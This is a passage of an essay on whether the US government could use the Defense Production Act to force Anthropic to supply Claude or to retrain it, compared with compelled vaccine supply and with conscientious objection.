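Alexander thought that forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would be less bad than designating it a supply chain risk. The government would have to look authoritarian in public to do it, and he considered this drawback "the system functioning as intended." The government also has to specify what it demands in an order to supply, which gives a court something definite to examine.

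Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) describes the powers in Title I of the Act in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government mostly uses the power to make a company fill defense orders before its other orders. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Presidents used this allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War but have barely used it since.

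Some uses of the title require the president to find that a material is scarce and critical, and that the military can't get it otherwise without causing real hardship in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In February the Pentagon could have said that Claude was scarce on its classified networks, though it would have been harder to say this of language models in general.

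Both Trump and Biden used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic to give vaccine-related contracts priority over other orders and to pay producers of medical supplies to expand. The vaccine makers wanted to sell, so the government was deciding who got scarce supplies first, not forcing an unwilling company to make vaccines. An expert quoted by Courthouse News said that no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or "to dictate its terms of service."

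The pandemic is therefore a weak precedent for coercing either Anthropic or a reluctant vaccine maker. The Act's wording would probably cover the vaccine maker more easily, at least if the company already sold the vaccine and the government did not require it to change the formula.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. In April a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would make it easier to justify an order for vaccines in an epidemic than an order for software in ordinary times. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so the bill would limit him less than it appears to. Whether or not the bill passed, the administration was still turning to the Act in October to increase fuel production, according to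 CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. Something can be both, as when a hospital depends on a ventilator it doesn't trust. But the hospital would keep using the ventilator while it looked for another, rather than order every ward to stop. Likewise, a government that considered Claude essential would not try to drive away Anthropic's customers.

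### Could the Act force a firm to change a model?

Rozenshtein distinguishes two orders the government might have given. The first would have demanded Claude without the contractual limits but left the model unchanged. The government would have called this the same product on new terms. Anthropic would have said the limits are part of its service and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad language about allocation favors the government.

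The other order would have made Anthropic retrain Claude to stop declining certain requests. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and it is unclear whether the Act covers products that a company doesn't already make. Some federal agencies think it does, but a Commerce Department regulation normally lets a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant such a power.

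In the nearest comparison, the FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of the cases because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority. The FBI was relying on a much weaker statute than the Defense Production Act, but an order to retrain a model would also raise a question about free speech. If deciding what a model will refuse is an editorial choice, the order might force the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled this question.

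No court had to decide either question, because the administration apparently dropped the threat and chose the designation instead, Lawfare reported.

The two orders differ more morally than they do legally. Anthropic could neither watch nor control Claude Gov after delivery, so lifting the contractual limits would only have released the Pentagon from a promise, with no work required from Anthropic's engineers. An order to retrain Claude would have required skilled people to spend weeks or months teaching it to do what they thought it should refuse.

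Lepora and Goodin don't blame a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, and a company that faced criminal penalties could likewise say that the government was mostly responsible. This excuse would apply fairly well to the released promise but less well to the retraining, because the law compels the company, and any engineer could resign.

A government also can't order people to do such work well. The Argument pointed out that Claude was then so poor at visual and spatial tasks that a weapon running on it would have endangered American troops. Alexander asked whether it was wise to get the AI for autonomous weapons from a company that strongly opposes such weapons.

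### Whose conscience does a company have?

The engineers who would do the retraining have consciences, but it is less clear that Anthropic, as a company, has one. The Daily Economy argues that owners, directors and executives run companies, and that their moral convictions shape what a company sells and to whom. On this view, when a company refuses to supply something, those people are exercising their freedom of conscience through their property and contracts.

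An appeal to the owners' conscience works well for a family business. In 2014 the US Supreme Court let Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft stores, leave certain contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance because the family that owned it objected on religious grounds. The appeal works less well for a company with thousands of investors, who may disagree about war or never have thought about it. Amodei can speak for himself, but he can't assume that his company's investors share his objections.

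The employees often have a better claim, since they would do the work. Thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, and The Argument describes Anthropic's employees as deeply invested in a mission at odds with training a killer robot. Still, a chief executive who refuses on employees' behalf should have some evidence of what they think. If most of them would happily do the work and the others could switch projects, overriding the company's refusal would force hardly anyone to act against their conscience.

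A person who refuses military service has more at stake than a company that refuses to supply software. A conscript can't resign, and the army may order him to kill. A company that has to sell software loses some control over its business, but its executives can leave. So it would be strange if a state could draft people but could never require a company to sell it software.

Countries that draft people often exempt those who object to killing. American law exempts those who oppose all war but not those who oppose only a particular war. Amodei would not qualify, because he objects neither to war nor, in principle, to fully autonomous weapons.

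But his main reason was a warning that the product wasn't ready, and an exemption for conscience is the wrong response to a warning. If an engineer says that a bridge will not carry trucks, the government can overrule her and accept the blame for a collapse, but the bridge will still collapse if she is right. Before a government forces a company to supply a product for a use the company considers unsafe, it should have the product independently tested for that use, even if it thinks companies have no conscience.

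On the remaining conflicts, Alexander says the social contract consists of the actual laws, which include freedom of contract and of conscience, so nobody has a further duty to help with what they believe is wrong. If a valid law does require a company to supply, it should either obey or disobey openly and accept the penalty. That rule seems fair for companies, as long as the penalty is the one in the statute and not one an official invents in anger.

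### Does the right to refuse give way sooner for vaccines?

Armies that excused objectors from fighting sometimes made them serve as medics. This makes sense if forcing a person to heal wrongs him less than forcing him to kill. A vaccine maker ordered to supply is like the medic. It can object to what the people it vaccinates may do later, but supplying the vaccine is a good act. The firm in the targeting system case would instead have to help design the killing itself.

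The need for compulsion also tends to be greater with vaccines. A government should force a firm to supply a product only if people will suffer serious harm without it, no willing supplier can provide it in time, and the firm gets a fair price. An epidemic with only one vaccine manufacturer can easily meet these conditions. Anthropic's case did not, because other companies were willing to sell the Pentagon a language model. An order to keep Claude running until those companies were ready might have been reasonable, but Amodei had offered to do that at nominal cost.

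Some weapons would also meet the conditions. If only certain interceptors could protect a city from missiles, the government would have about as good a case for taking them as for taking vaccines. Its case for ordering autonomous drones that hunt people would be weaker, even if they were just as useful, because it might be ordering the firm to take part in a wrong. An elected government has authority to settle many disputes, but that authority doesn't make a wrongful killing permissible.

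Some orders for a vaccine also have more force than others. When a government demands doses for people threatened by an epidemic, it enforces a claim they already have against the firm. If it demands doses only for healthy troops who are about to invade a neighbor, it can't appeal to that claim, and the vaccine maker's reason to refuse begins to resemble the weapon maker's.
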